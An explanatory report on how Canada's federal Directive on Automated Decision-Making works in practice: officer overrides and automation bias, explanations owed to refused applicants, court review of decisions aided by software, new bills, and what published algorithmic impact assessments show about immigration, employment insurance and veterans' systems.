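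In one office, all 20 overrides correct a mistake, so officers catch 40% of the errors and 30 wrong decisions remain. In the second office, only five of the 20 overrides correct a mistake, and the other 15 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. That office ends up with 60 wrong decisions, more than the software would have made alone.

Researchers face the same ambiguity. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations, but also reported participants' accuracy. A department needs both measures too. To measure accuracy, it could have a second officer decide a random sample of files without seeing the software's output, then compare the two officers' decisions.

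Time per file would help show how closely officers review each case. An officer who decides 70 files in seven hours has six minutes for each. If the department introduces a scoring tool and raises the target to 210 files, the officer has two minutes for each. The extra speed might come from better organized files, or from officers no longer reading them. The efficiency gains that the immigration department measured for Chinook, for example, don't show which happened, because efficiency doesn't measure accuracy.

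The draft clause on overrides didn't require a record of how long officers spent, or publication of the override rate. Departments do have a general duty to publish information on a system's effectiveness and efficiency, and an override rate would fit there.

Recording overrides could also discourage them. If only officers who disagree with the software have to fill in a form, disagreeing takes extra effort, and extra effort made people in the labelling experiment less likely to correct errors. *Human review*, part of a toolkit for organizations that use AI from the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends logging reviewers' decisions in general, including overrides and what the reviewer considered. Doing this for every file would be slow. A department could instead ask for brief reasons on a random selection of files, whether or not the officer agreed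 with the software, so that disagreeing would take no extra work.

### The case for a named officer

Catching errors is only one reason to have a person decide. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list many roles a human can play in an automated process, including taking responsibility for the outcome, giving reasons for it, showing respect for the person affected, and slowing the process down. They recommend that lawmakers specify which role they want the human to play, since someone who is good at one may be bad at another.

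A responsible officer has several advantages for the roofer. The officer can telephone him about the invoices, recognize the name of a local contractor, or accept a bank statement that the software has no field for, and has the authority to depart from the score. If the decision is wrong, the department knows who made it and can ask why. The harm from a careless officer is also limited to the people whose files that officer handles, while a software fault can affect every applicant in the country on the same day.

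Human approval slows decisions down, which is an advantage when they are hard to undo. If an officer must approve each stopped payment, a faulty update can't cut off 10,000 people overnight. This would hold even if the officer judged individual cases no better than the software, because the officer would see from a sudden pile of 10,000 files that something was wrong.

The same protection would apply to AI agents. An agent handling claims in a Level III system could gather documents and prepare a recommendation, but a human would have to make the final decision. Blycha and colleagues propose software that enforces this by passing the decision to a responsible person, which would be safer than relying on instructions given to the agent.

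All of this depends on the officer having enough time and knowledge to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes responsibility depend on whether the system's behaviour can be traced to someone who understood and could influence it. An officer with two minutes per file and an unexplained score barely meets that condition, even though their name is on the letter. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises privacy in the EU's own institutions, warned organizations against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The officer may take the blame for a problem that began with the people who designed the tool or set the quota.

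Organizations can also misjudge how much their staff decide. According to Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were likely relying on automated decisions without meaningful human involvement and didn't realize it. The sample was small, and private recruitment differs from Canadian government decision-making. But a department that fills in its own AIA could make the same mistake by describing an officer as the decision-maker because the officer's name is on the file.

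A stricter legal definition might help, but the UK's experience suggests that wording alone won't be enough. UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the framework is ambiguous and encourages token involvement. The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance is more concrete. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the human assessor must consider all relevant factors, including those that the algorithm didn't use. In the roofer's case, the officer would have to read the invoices as well as the score, and an auditor could check whether the officer had opened them.

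EDPS (2026), a checklist on human intervention, advises organizations to match the strength of oversight to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes for high-risk decisions. The Directive already does this in outline by requiring a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but neither the 2023 text nor the draft sets minimum standards for officers' working conditions. The Treasury Board could require departments to set a maximum number of files per officer at those levels, test officers regularly with recommendations known to be wrong, and publish the results. A file limit would cost money and might make applicants wait longer, since much of the appeal of automation is that each officer can handle more cases. The delay would probably be worth it for a decision that causes someone to lose their home, but might not be for one that an officer could reverse the next morning.

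## What explanation is a person owed, and can a court enforce the Directive?

When a department uses a system at Level II or above to help it refuse someone, it must explain its reasons in plain language. At Level I, it only has to publish a general account of how the system works. Courts can set aside a refusal that is unreasonable or unfair, but a breach of the Directive alone probably doesn't make a refusal unlawful.

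The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set these duties to explain in the 2023 text, and its November 2024 draft described in much more detail what an explanation should contain. IAB Canada lists public explanations among the key elements of the adopted text, so some of that detail may remain.

### Notice before a decision

Under the 2023 text, a department with a Level II system had to give plain-language notice through every service channel it used, whether online, in person, by mail or by telephone. At Levels III and IV, it also had to publish documentation about the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft would extend the notice to Level I and, at Levels III and IV, would require it to direct clients to the published explanation.

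The draft also changed the content of the notice. The 2023 wording required departments to tell clients that an automated system would undertake the decision "in whole or in part", while the draft would require them to say that a system would make or assist the decision. A department whose officers sign every refusal might argue that no part of its decisions is automated, but it could hardly deny that a score assists the officer who reads it.

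The notice describes the service rather than the person's own file, so the roofer from the last section would learn that the benefit program uses software, but not that the software had given his claim a low score. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft lets him opt out or ask for an officer to handle his claim from the start.

Notice is mainly useful if it helps people prepare. If the roofer knew that the software had trouble with handwritten invoices, he could attach bank statements, but a sentence about "automated tools" at the bottom of a web page wouldn't help him do that.

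### The general and individual explanations

The general explanation is the same for everyone. Under the draft, a department would publish it on its website, link to it from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and cover:

- the system's role in the decision-making process
- the input data, where it comes from and how the department collects it
- the criteria and operations the system applies to that data
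- the results of any reviews or audits
- the output, and what someone needs to know to interpret it
- the main factors behind a decision

At Levels II to IV, the department also owes an individual explanation when it denies a benefit or service, or takes regulatory action, such as suspending a licence. The draft would require the department to give the reason for the decision and the main factors behind the system's output (for example, the weights of certain factors), and to explain how officers used that output. The Government of Canada had acknowledged in the third review that the Directive lacked criteria for a meaningful explanation, and the draft's list would largely fix that.

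Some people who are worse off because of the software would still get no individual explanation. If a Level I system helps refuse someone, the department can refer them to a general explanation on its website. If a Level II system puts a visa application in a slower queue and an officer approves it five months later, no explanation is required because nothing was denied, even if the applicant missed the wedding they were travelling for. Das and colleagues argue that the immigration department's AIA doesn't adequately capture the harm of waiting, and the explanation requirement has the same gap.

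### An adequate explanation of one refusal

Suppose an officer refuses the roofer's claim after seeing the score of 38. An adequate letter might read:

> We refused your claim because you needed to have earned at least $8,000 in the year before your injury, and we could confirm only $5,400. Before an officer read your claim, a computer program compared it with past claims and scored its likely eligibility at 38 out of 100. The score was low mainly because no employer had reported earnings for you and the program could not read most of your invoices. We built the program mostly from the claims of people with pay slips, so its scores are less reliable for self-employed people. An officer fully checks every claim that scores below 50. The officer who checked yours read all 19 invoices and accepted nine. The other ten, worth $6,150, had no date or no customer's name. If you can confirm at least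 $2,600 of that amount with bank statements or letters from customers, you will meet the earnings requirement. You can ask us to reconsider by April 30, and an officer who has not worked on your claim will decide it. If you still disagree, you can appeal to the benefit tribunal. The enclosed sheet explains both steps and gives the address of our public description of the program.

Most of this follows from the draft, but the warning about self-employed people and the $2,600 figure go further. They are probably the most useful parts, because the warning gives the roofer a reason to question the score and the figure shows him what to send.

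A department could fairly object to writing every letter this way. If the software looks for fraud, naming the exact signal could help dishonest applicants avoid it, so the letter might have to describe the concern more generally. Some models also combine so many factors that any short list is an approximation. The department should then say so, because a clear but inaccurate explanation could lead the applicant to send the wrong evidence.

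Many refusal letters are much less helpful. In *Haghshenas v. Canada*, a 2023 Federal Court work permit case, the applicant learned from the letter only that the officer, based on the purpose of the visit, was not satisfied he would leave Canada. The officer's notes in the department's case management system showed that the main problem was the applicant's business plan. He complained that the notes hadn't come with the letter, but the judge saw no merit in this because applicants who want the working file must ask for it. Under the Directive, by contrast, the explanation should come with the refusal if a Level II or higher system is involved.

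Publishing more documents doesn't necessarily help applicants understand their own refusals. Das and colleagues compared the official documents on the visitor visa triage system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The documents emphasized transparency, but applicants were using other people's experiences to work out how decisions were made. People who post about their visas may have had more trouble than most, and the comparison can't show whether their letters met the Directive's requirements. Still, it suggests that many of these applicants didn't get the kind of answer they needed.

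### Recourse

The Directive creates no appeal. Under the 2023 text, departments had to provide "any applicable recourse options" already available for challenging the decision. As of October 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still described this as a duty at every impact level.

A person's options therefore depend on the program. Someone refused employment insurance can ask for a reconsideration and then appeal to a tribunal. Someone refused a visitor visa has no tribunal and can only apply again, ask the department to reconsider, or ask the Federal Court for judicial review. The department could comply fully with the recourse clause by telling visa applicants about those three options.

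The draft went further and would have made the assistant deputy minister responsible for ensuring that recourse is timely, effective and easy to access. IAB Canada says the adopted text has "specific recourse and documentation requirements", which may refer to this change. An assistant deputy minister can't set up a tribunal, which takes legislation, but could speed up reconsiderations or have the second officer decide without seeing the software's score, since the score might lead that officer to repeat the mistake.

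All this recourse lets clients challenge only the decision. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft gives them a separate way to challenge the system itself, for example by asking for a new bias test. The draft's rule on recording complaints wouldn't give the person who complained a right to a result.

### How a court reviews a decision

In judicial review, a court decides whether a government decision was lawful but doesn't normally make the decision again. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the current approach in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a case about the government's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to two Russian spies.

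Courts presume that they should review a decision for reasonableness. A decision is reasonable if it follows from a coherent and rational line of reasoning and the relevant facts and law justify it. The court reads the decision-maker's reasons with respect and looks for justification, transparency and intelligibility. The applicant has to prove that the decision is unreasonable, and minor flaws aren't enough. The court won't reweigh the evidence except in exceptional circumstances.

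*Vavilov* also requires reasons to reflect the stakes. If a decision has particularly harsh consequences for someone, the decision-maker must explain why the decision best reflects what the legislature intended. This could help a person facing a permanent loss, whatever impact level the AIA assigned to the system.

Procedural fairness is a separate question, and courts defer less to the decision-maker on it. The judge in *Haghshenas* reviewed it for correctness, meaning the court decides for itself whether the process was fair.

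In the roofer's case, a court would probably reject an officer's note that read only "Score 38, refused", because it doesn't connect the score to the legal requirement of $8,000 in earnings. If the officer wrote instead that ten invoices had no date or customer's name, the court would probably uphold the refusal. But the low score might have led the officer to read the invoices so strictly. The court reviews the reasons the officer gave, and may be unable to tell how much the score influenced them.

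### Can a breach of the Directive make a decision unlawful?

Courts will enforce statutes and regulations against departments, but usually not internal directives. In the late 1970s, the Supreme Court held in the first of two cases called *Martineau v. Matsqui Institution* that a prison commissioner's directives weren't law, even though a statute authorized the commissioner to issue them. In the second, it held that courts could still review prison discipline for fairness, so the prisoner had a right to a fair process even without the directives.

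Teresa Scassa's *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision-Making* (2021) examines the Directive alongside the ordinary law of fairness. She found that the Directive builds many of the same values into automated systems, but that it is an internal instrument enforced within government, and the people affected can't enforce it directly.

The Directive arguably has more legal force than this, because it is mandatory, public and general, and the Treasury Board issues it under statutory authority. In a 2009 case about advertising on Vancouver's buses, the Supreme Court accepted that a policy with these features can count as law when a government tries to justify limiting a Charter right. But the Court was deciding whether a government could rely on its own policy, so it didn't address whether a refused applicant could sue over a missing peer review.

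An applicant's better option is the doctrine of legitimate expectations. If a public authority has promised to follow a procedure, or has consistently followed one, fairness can require it to follow that procedure. The promise must be clear, unambiguous and unqualified. The doctrine can entitle someone to a procedure but never to a particular outcome. In *Agraira v. Canada* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that published immigration guidelines had created a legitimate expectation, but found that the government had met it.

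The duty to explain a refusal fits this doctrine fairly well, because the Directive is public and the duty is specific. The duty to allow human involvement "when appropriate" is much vaguer. A government lawyer could also argue that the Directive is a set of instructions to officials, with no commitment to clients, and that departments can seek exceptions from it.

A published AIA may be a better basis for the argument. If the immigration department stated in a system's AIA that officers make every refusal, and the software then refused someone by itself, that applicant could cite a specific public statement about the program they had applied to.

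An applicant can also cite the Directive as context for a decision, because under *Vavilov* courts read reasons in light of publicly available policies that informed the decision-maker's work. But most of the Directive's requirements concern how a department builds and launches a system, and an officer deciding one claim probably never consults them.

The prospects therefore depend on which requirement the department breached. The table gives a rough assessment.

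| Breach | Best argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal comes without an explanation | Inadequate reasons, or a legitimate expectation | The officer's notes may supply the reasons |
| The department gave no notice of the software | A legitimate expectation | Notice may have made no difference to the case |
| Nobody tested the system for bias | Unreasonableness, or discrimination under human rights law | The applicant must connect the missing test to the refusal |
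| Software makes the final decision at Level III | No legal authority to leave the decision to software | A statute may allow it, as section 186.1 does in immigration |

It is particularly unclear how far a tribunal has the authority to delegate its decisions to AI for the sake of efficiency. Torkin Manes, a Toronto law firm, counts this among several questions that mostly remain unresolved.

The Directive can also help an applicant by creating evidence. Departments must document the decisions of their automated systems, so a court may be able to see what the software produced. For software owned by a company, the 2023 text also required the government to keep the right to access and test it when a court case made this necessary. A department that followed this clause shouldn't be able to cite the vendor's trade secrets as the reason it has no evidence to give the court. But the right belongs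 to the government, so the applicant would have to persuade the court to order disclosure, usually without knowing what the records contain.

### The Federal Court and immigration software

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, wanted to start a business installing and servicing elevators and escalators in British Columbia. In October 2021 he applied for a work permit meant for entrepreneurs and self-employed people. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the application in March 2022. According to the officer's notes, the business plan projected more than $540,000 in first-year profit without evidence of a single potential client or contract, and left out the cost of suitable industrial or warehouse space.

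Haghshenas argued that Chinook, the department's spreadsheet tool for processing applications, made the process unfair because the officer had reached the decision with the help of artificial intelligence. He also argued that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input and how this affected the results.

Justice Henry Brown rejected both arguments and dismissed the case. He accepted that AI had assembled input for the decision, but found that an officer had made the decision. The court's job was to review the officer's decision and the record, whether or not the department had used AI. He wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

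The judgment never mentions the Directive, so it doesn't decide whether a breach would matter. The case was also a poor test of the broader argument, because the business plan was weak and the Directive may not cover Chinook. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* suggests that the judge may even have been wrong to treat the tool as AI.

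The Directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision, but in the judgment Justice Brown gave the officer's decision as one of two reasons why the software was irrelevant. An applicant can therefore have a right under the Directive to an explanation of the software's role, even if a court treats that role as irrelevant.

*Haghshenas* is weak authority for refusals made by software alone, which the Directive allows at Levels I and II. In those cases, the court would have no officer's judgment to defer to, and the system's output would have to supply the reasons or at least the record.

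The judge also found that visa applicants are owed close to the minimum level of procedural fairness, because they have no unqualified right to enter Canada. He relied on an earlier ruling that fairness requires particularly little when an applicant can apply again without hardship. Someone who can prove that a refusal would cause a permanent loss might be able to claim a fuller process. Haghshenas argued that the refusal was final and would hurt his life and business, but the judge wasn't persuaded.

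Afzal Raja, whom the department refused a work permit four days before it refused Haghshenas, also challenged its reliance on Chinook, according to CILA, an association of immigration lawyers. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), Justice Battista considered the use of Chinook in refusing study permit and visa applications. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the case from Administrative Law Matters, says the applicants were entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology, and that Chinook probably shouldn't be called artificial intelligence.

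Applicants can do better when technology supplies the evidence against them. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), the government had persuaded a tribunal to take away two Somali women's refugee status, partly by comparing photographs. The women suspected that officials had used facial recognition software, but the tribunal let the government withhold how it had found the matching photographs. The Federal Court set the decision aside. The women stood to lose protection they already had, and the disputed photographs were central to the case against them. Haghshenas had much less at stake legally, and he didn't identify any specific error that Chinook had introduced into his file.

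Apparently no court has yet set aside a decision because a department breached the Directive. The strongest case would probably involve a system the Directive clearly covers, a refusal with serious consequences, a specific missing safeguard, and evidence that the safeguard could have changed the result. Most applicants would struggle to get that evidence because the department holds nearly all of it.

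### Stopping a decision while the court reviews it

An application for judicial review doesn't normally suspend the decision. If the government orders someone to leave Canada, it can usually carry out the removal while the case is pending. There are exceptions, such as an automatic delay for some refused refugee claimants. Otherwise, the person must ask the court for a stay, a temporary order suspending the decision.

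The Supreme Court set the test in *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1994). The applicant must show all of the following:

1. The case raises a serious issue.
2. The applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay.
3. The balance of convenience favours a stay, meaning that the applicant would suffer more without one than the other side and the public would with one.

"Irreparable" refers to the kind of harm, not its size. It is harm that money can't make up for or a court can't undo later. Judges expect evidence of it and won't act on speculation.

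Suppose the roofer had been receiving the benefit and the department's software stopped his payments. He could probably show a serious issue if the stated reason did not address his invoices. Irreparable harm would be harder to show, because the department could repay the money if he won. He would need evidence of further harm, such as an eviction notice. If he got the stay, the payments would normally continue until the court decided the case.

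A stay wouldn't help him if the department had refused his first application, because suspending the refusal wouldn't start any payments. He would need an order requiring the department to pay him in the meantime. Courts are more reluctant to grant such orders, and since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, applicants for them have had to show a strong case at the outset, not just a serious issue.

A visa applicant has the same problem. Someone abroad has 60 days to ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge a refusal. If the trip is for a wedding in three weeks, the wedding will almost certainly be over before a judge rules. Even if the applicant wins, the court usually only sends the application back to a different officer, and the software might sort it the same way again.

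### Bills and proposals in 2025 and 2026

Parliament hasn't put the Directive's duties into a statute. Bill C-36, the main 2026 bill on automated decisions, covers private organizations. The government tabled it on 15 June.

According to Blakes, a Canadian law firm, the bill defines automated decision systems almost as broadly as the Directive does. Organizations that use them for predictions, recommendations or decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect would have to publish a general account of that use and explain individual results to the people affected on request. Gowling WLG, another law firm, notes that the same section deals with human review.

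The bill's enforcement would be much stronger than the Directive's. According to the Government of Canada (2026), a commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Fines for the most serious offences could reach $25 million or 5% of global revenue. If Parliament passes the bill, a regulator could order a bank to explain a loan refusal made using software, while a federal department that refuses a benefit would still owe its explanation mainly under an internal policy.

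Some provinces have gone further than Ottawa in regulating their own institutions. Etemad reports that Manitoba's statute on public-sector AI received royal assent on 1 June 2026, making Manitoba the second province, after Ontario, with such a statute. Regulations for Ontario's AI provisions were still pending in July. Neither statute binds federal departments.

The Privacy Act, which has governed how federal institutions handle personal information since 1983, is a more likely place for federal duties. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat held a public consultation on reforming it that ran until 10 July 2026. Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that the proposals would add AI transparency, mandatory privacy impact assessments and explicit duties on automated decisions to the Act. The Secretariat promised to report its findings in the winter of 2026–27, so a bill is probably some way off.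 The Canadian Bar Association agrees with many of the changes but wants stronger transparency, according to CBA National Magazine's *Bringing the Privacy Act into the digital age* (2026).

The reform could apply to the more than 250 institutions covered by the Privacy Act, including the Canada Revenue Agency, compared with about 97 under the Directive. Parliament would still have to decide what happens when an institution breaks the new rules. The Act currently lets people go to the Federal Court when an institution refuses them access to their personal information, but not over most other breaches. Unless Parliament widens that right, a refused applicant might have a statutory right to an explanation but no direct way to make a department provide it.

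## What do the published assessments show about how departments use it?

By the spring of 2026, departments had published an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) for at least 27 systems, 12 of them at the immigration department. Most of these systems sort files, approve straightforward applications or help employees work faster. No published assessment is known to have reached Level IV.

### How many assessments there are

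The table counts each system once, in the year its assessment first appeared. It combines records on the Open Government Portal with two lists of immigration systems. One is Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament. The other is the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*.

| Department | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Year unclear | Total | Confirmed levels |
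|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 12 | Seven at II |
| Employment and Social Development | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | One at I |
| Veterans Affairs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | None |
| Public Services and Procurement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | None |
| Royal Canadian Mounted Police | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | None |
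| Canada Border Services Agency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Public Health Agency | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Transport Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Treasury Board Secretariat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 27 | Eight |

The true total is probably a little higher. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 published assessments in August 2024, and at least seven have appeared since, which would make 29. One of those may be a duplicate, because the Open Government Portal has two records for the same employment insurance model.

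Departments published seven assessments in 2024, more than in any other year, and the timing suggests that a deadline contributed. Existing systems had until 25 April 2024 to meet several of the requirements added in 2023. Five of the seven assessments appeared by that date, and the immigration department published one, for its passport program, on the deadline.

Kaye found that the immigration department already accounted for nearly half of the published assessments in 2024. The department handles huge numbers of similar applications, which makes automation attractive, so its large share doesn't prove that it follows the Directive more carefully than others. A department with no assessments may have no covered systems. The Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides refugee claims, told Parliament in 2023 that it had done no AIAs and had bought no AI or automated decision-making services.

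Official documents confirm the levels of only eight of the 27 systems. None of the eight is above Level II, but some of the other 19 could be. The portal's search results show each assessment's department, dates and file formats but not its level, so anyone looking for a Level IV system has to open the forms one by one. The Secretariat could fix this by adding the level to each record.

### What the systems do

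The immigration department's list includes nine tools that automate part of a decision, and they automate only approvals, not refusals. Seven approve eligibility (or, for privately sponsored refugees, the sponsor's part of the application), and an officer makes the final decision. The other two can give final approval to some applications without an officer. One handled emergency travel for Ukrainians, and the other handles electronic travel authorizations, which visitors from many visa-exempt countries need before they fly to Canada.

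Automating approvals but not refusals is a sensible way to limit the damage from errors, although people the software doesn't approve may wait longer. The Ukrainian tool also shows that software already makes final decisions at Level II. The department used rules written by officers, with no AI, to let some people into the country during a war, when a slow approval could have done more harm than a mistaken one.

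The newer assessments are more varied. The Open Government Portal has two from the federal police, one for a tool that classifies images and videos of child sexual exploitation and one for a tool that transcribes and translates recordings. It also has the immigration department's assessment of facial recognition for passports. The Treasury Board Secretariat assessed its own hiring pilot. The most recent assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), covers an assistant for the employees who handle public servants' pay.

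### The employment insurance model

Employment and Social Development Canada built its model to clear a backlog of recalculations. When new information arrives about an employment insurance claim, the department has to recalculate the benefit to check whether it paid the right amount. It has received about 300,000 of these files a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model, a random forest, predicts whether a recalculation will raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" files and give the others priority.

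The assessment describes this as partial automation, meaning the software supports an officer. But when the model puts a file in the "no change" group, an officer looks at it only if it is picked for a random spot check or the claimant asks about it. A claimant who is owed money and doesn't know to ask therefore depends on the spot check.

The department reported that the model accurately identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". The form doesn't make clear whether this means that 90% of the files the model puts in this group belong there, or that the model finds 90% of the files that belong there. If the first reading is right, closing 100,000 files in this group would leave about 10,000 wrong payments uncorrected, some too low and some too high.

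The model scored 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation, which placed it at Level I without any deduction. Eighteen of the 30 risk points came from its data. Seven questions rate the decision's effects on a four-step scale, and the department chose the mildest answer to each, including "reversible" and "brief". It had not done a Gender-based Analysis Plus of the data, which Level I doesn't require, or consulted anyone outside government.

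The written answers give little reason to trust the ratings. To explain why the effects are reversible, the department wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers focus on critical tasks. That answer doesn't explain how an underpaid claimant would get the money they were owed. The department repeated the same paragraph to justify its ratings for rights and for equality and privacy, and in three answers about the project's benefits.

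Some answers on the form also seem to contradict each other. The department reported that the system would connect to other IT systems, which added four risk points. It then earned a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other system. The one point made no difference to the level. A reviewer comparing the answers would probably have noticed the contradiction, but Level I systems don't get a reviewer.

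The older assessment that gave 27 points and Level II almost certainly covers the same model. If both versions of the questionnaire used today's percentage bands, the maximum score must have been below about 108 in the older version and close to 120 or more in the later one. A new questionnaire could therefore remove the requirement for outside review even though the model still did the same job.

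### The visitor visa system

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's triage model for visitor visas approves eligibility in some simple cases. The department's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom it had approved to visit in the past ten years. A past approval is a reasonable sign of a simple file, but it can't help first-time applicants.

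After the software automatically approves an applicant's eligibility, an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible, including their criminal record and any security concerns. The officer can reopen the eligibility question if something looks wrong. According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers* (2022), the software never recommends a refusal.

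Das and colleagues, who studied the assessment, report that the department also keeps the triage rules and the system's analysis from its officers. This should reduce automation bias because officers have no score to defer to, but an officer may still guess from the type of files in the queue that the software classed them as difficult. Officers who don't know the rules will also find it harder to notice a bad one.

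The assessment put the system at Level II, where effects are typically short-term and likely reversible. That is fair for many visitors, since someone refused a holiday visa can apply again. But in the online discussions that Das and colleagues collected, one woman whose parents had been refused once wanted them with her when she gave birth in November, and a visa issued in January would have come too late.

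Her story can't show that the software caused any harm, because officers make the refusals. The sample is also small. Of the 3,227 posts the researchers collected from five Reddit forums, only about 5% (roughly 160) fell into the groups they linked specifically to visitor visas. The study does show that the form would have done little to help these applicants. The form gives few details about which characteristics the model uses or how the sorting affects results, and only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

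The assessment appeared on the Open Government Portal on 21 January 2022. Three days later, the department announced that it was extending the system to all overseas visitor visa applications. The department published before launch, which the Directive didn't yet require, but three days gave outsiders hardly any time to object. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that the department's automated tools sort hundreds of thousands of temporary resident applications a year.

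### The veterans' mental health benefit

Veterans Affairs Canada used automation to start covering mental health treatment sooner. The department had covered treatment only after a favourable decision on a veteran's disability benefits, which could take a long time. According to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Veterans Health Care Regulations* (2022), some veterans paid for treatment themselves while they waited, and others went without.

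Since 1 April 2022, veterans who apply for a disability benefit for certain mental health conditions have automatically qualified for treatment coverage. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) explains that they don't need to apply separately, and that the change also covered veterans who were already waiting. An official still has to decide the disability claim, but veterans can see a therapist before then.

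Some of the software's mistakes are easier to reverse than others. If it wrongly gives someone coverage, the government pays for some treatment and can stop. If it misses an eligible veteran, the person may go months without care, and the regulatory statement lists an increased risk of suicide among the effects of mental health problems. The questionnaire has only one reversibility question for the whole system, so an assessor thinking mainly about mistaken payments could choose "reversible" in good faith and overlook the more serious error of missing an eligible veteran.

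This system also provides the strongest case in the group against slow reviews, because each month of extra testing before April 2022 would have left veterans waiting under the old rules. A good review would have focused on eligible veterans the software might miss, for example by checking whether it recognized every eligible condition however the applicant described it.

It is unclear whether the Directive required this assessment. If the regulations fix the list of conditions and the software only matches applications to that list, it may be applying a clear legal rule, which the Directive doesn't cover. The Directive probably does apply if the software has to interpret vague descriptions of symptoms. The department published an assessment anyway, in late 2022, more than six months after veterans began to qualify.

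### Why the AI Register has so many more systems

The federal AI Register contains many more systems than the assessments cover. Its first version listed 409 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The government compiled it from existing sources, including Algorithmic Impact Assessments, access to information requests and answers to questions in Parliament.

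The register lists AI systems used for any purpose, but the Directive applies only to administrative decisions, including those automated without AI. The difference of 382 between the 409 register entries and the 27 published assessments is therefore not the number of missing assessments. For example, three of the seven immigration systems in the 2023 parliamentary reply use no AI, so they add to the number of assessments but don't belong on the register.

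Most of the systems on the register may not need an assessment, or may not need to publish one yet. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that 44% were in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production. Many of those in production help with office work such as translation, legal research or computer code. Others belong to bodies excluded from the directive, including a Canada Revenue Agency tool that looks for fraudulent transactions.

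Counting the systems that use personal information gives a better, though still rough, estimate of how many need an assessment. Of the 409 systems, 88 (about 21%) use it. If 39% of those were in production, the same share as in the whole register, there would be about 34. That is close to the number of published assessments, but it doesn't show that nearly all the systems that need an assessment have one, because some of the 34 would make no administrative decisions and about a quarter of all entries don't specify their data practices.

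The immigration department's list shows that whether a system is assessed depends heavily on the tests for scope. The department did no AIA for electronic travel authorizations because it built that system before the requirement existed. As a result, software gives final approval to some travellers without a published assessment, even though a tool that only prepares files for an officer may have one.

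The same list marks an assessment as "not required" for four sorting tools, including one for study permits, because they don't make or recommend a decision about a client. That reasoning is incomplete, because the Directive also covers software that only assists an officer's judgment. Officers wrote the rules for all four tools from their own experience or policy. The department is right if the rules only send files to an office with spare staff, but it should probably have done an assessment if they separate files that look risky. The list gives "file properties" as the basis for sorting, which could describe either kind of rule.

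None of the 27 assessments covers the border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. It may be too old to need an assessment, or the national security exclusion may apply, but the register doesn't give enough information to tell.

Joanna Redden's Tracking Automated Government register, based at Western University, is an independent inventory of automated tools in Canadian government. Das and colleagues cite its finding that only 4% of 303 tools, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. This is strong evidence that the public can learn very little about most of the tools, but weak evidence that departments broke the Directive, because tools didn't have to pass the Directive's five tests to be listed.

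### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues analyzed all 409 entries in the register. They counted features such as intended users, development status and vendors, then coded the written descriptions by hand. They used an existing framework that examines the technology behind government algorithms, the organization around it, and the judgment left to employees.

The study's best-known finding is that about 86% of the systems are for internal use. This figure refers to the intended users, so it doesn't show that the effects stay inside government. A tool that officers use to review employers' applications to hire foreign workers counts as internal, although it could affect whether an employer gets permission. The study's abstract also describes the 86% as "deployed", which is an overstatement because 44% of the register was still in development.

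The researchers found that entries usually describe what a tool can do and how much time it should save. Few explain how employees learn to use it, what they should do when it is wrong, or how much freedom they have to disagree with it. Many entries for error-prone tasks, such as classifying or summarizing documents, don't mention uncertainty. The researchers also found few completed AIAs among the entries, though they don't give a number or estimate how many systems needed an AIA. Chinook, the disputed immigration spreadsheet, doesn't appear under that name.

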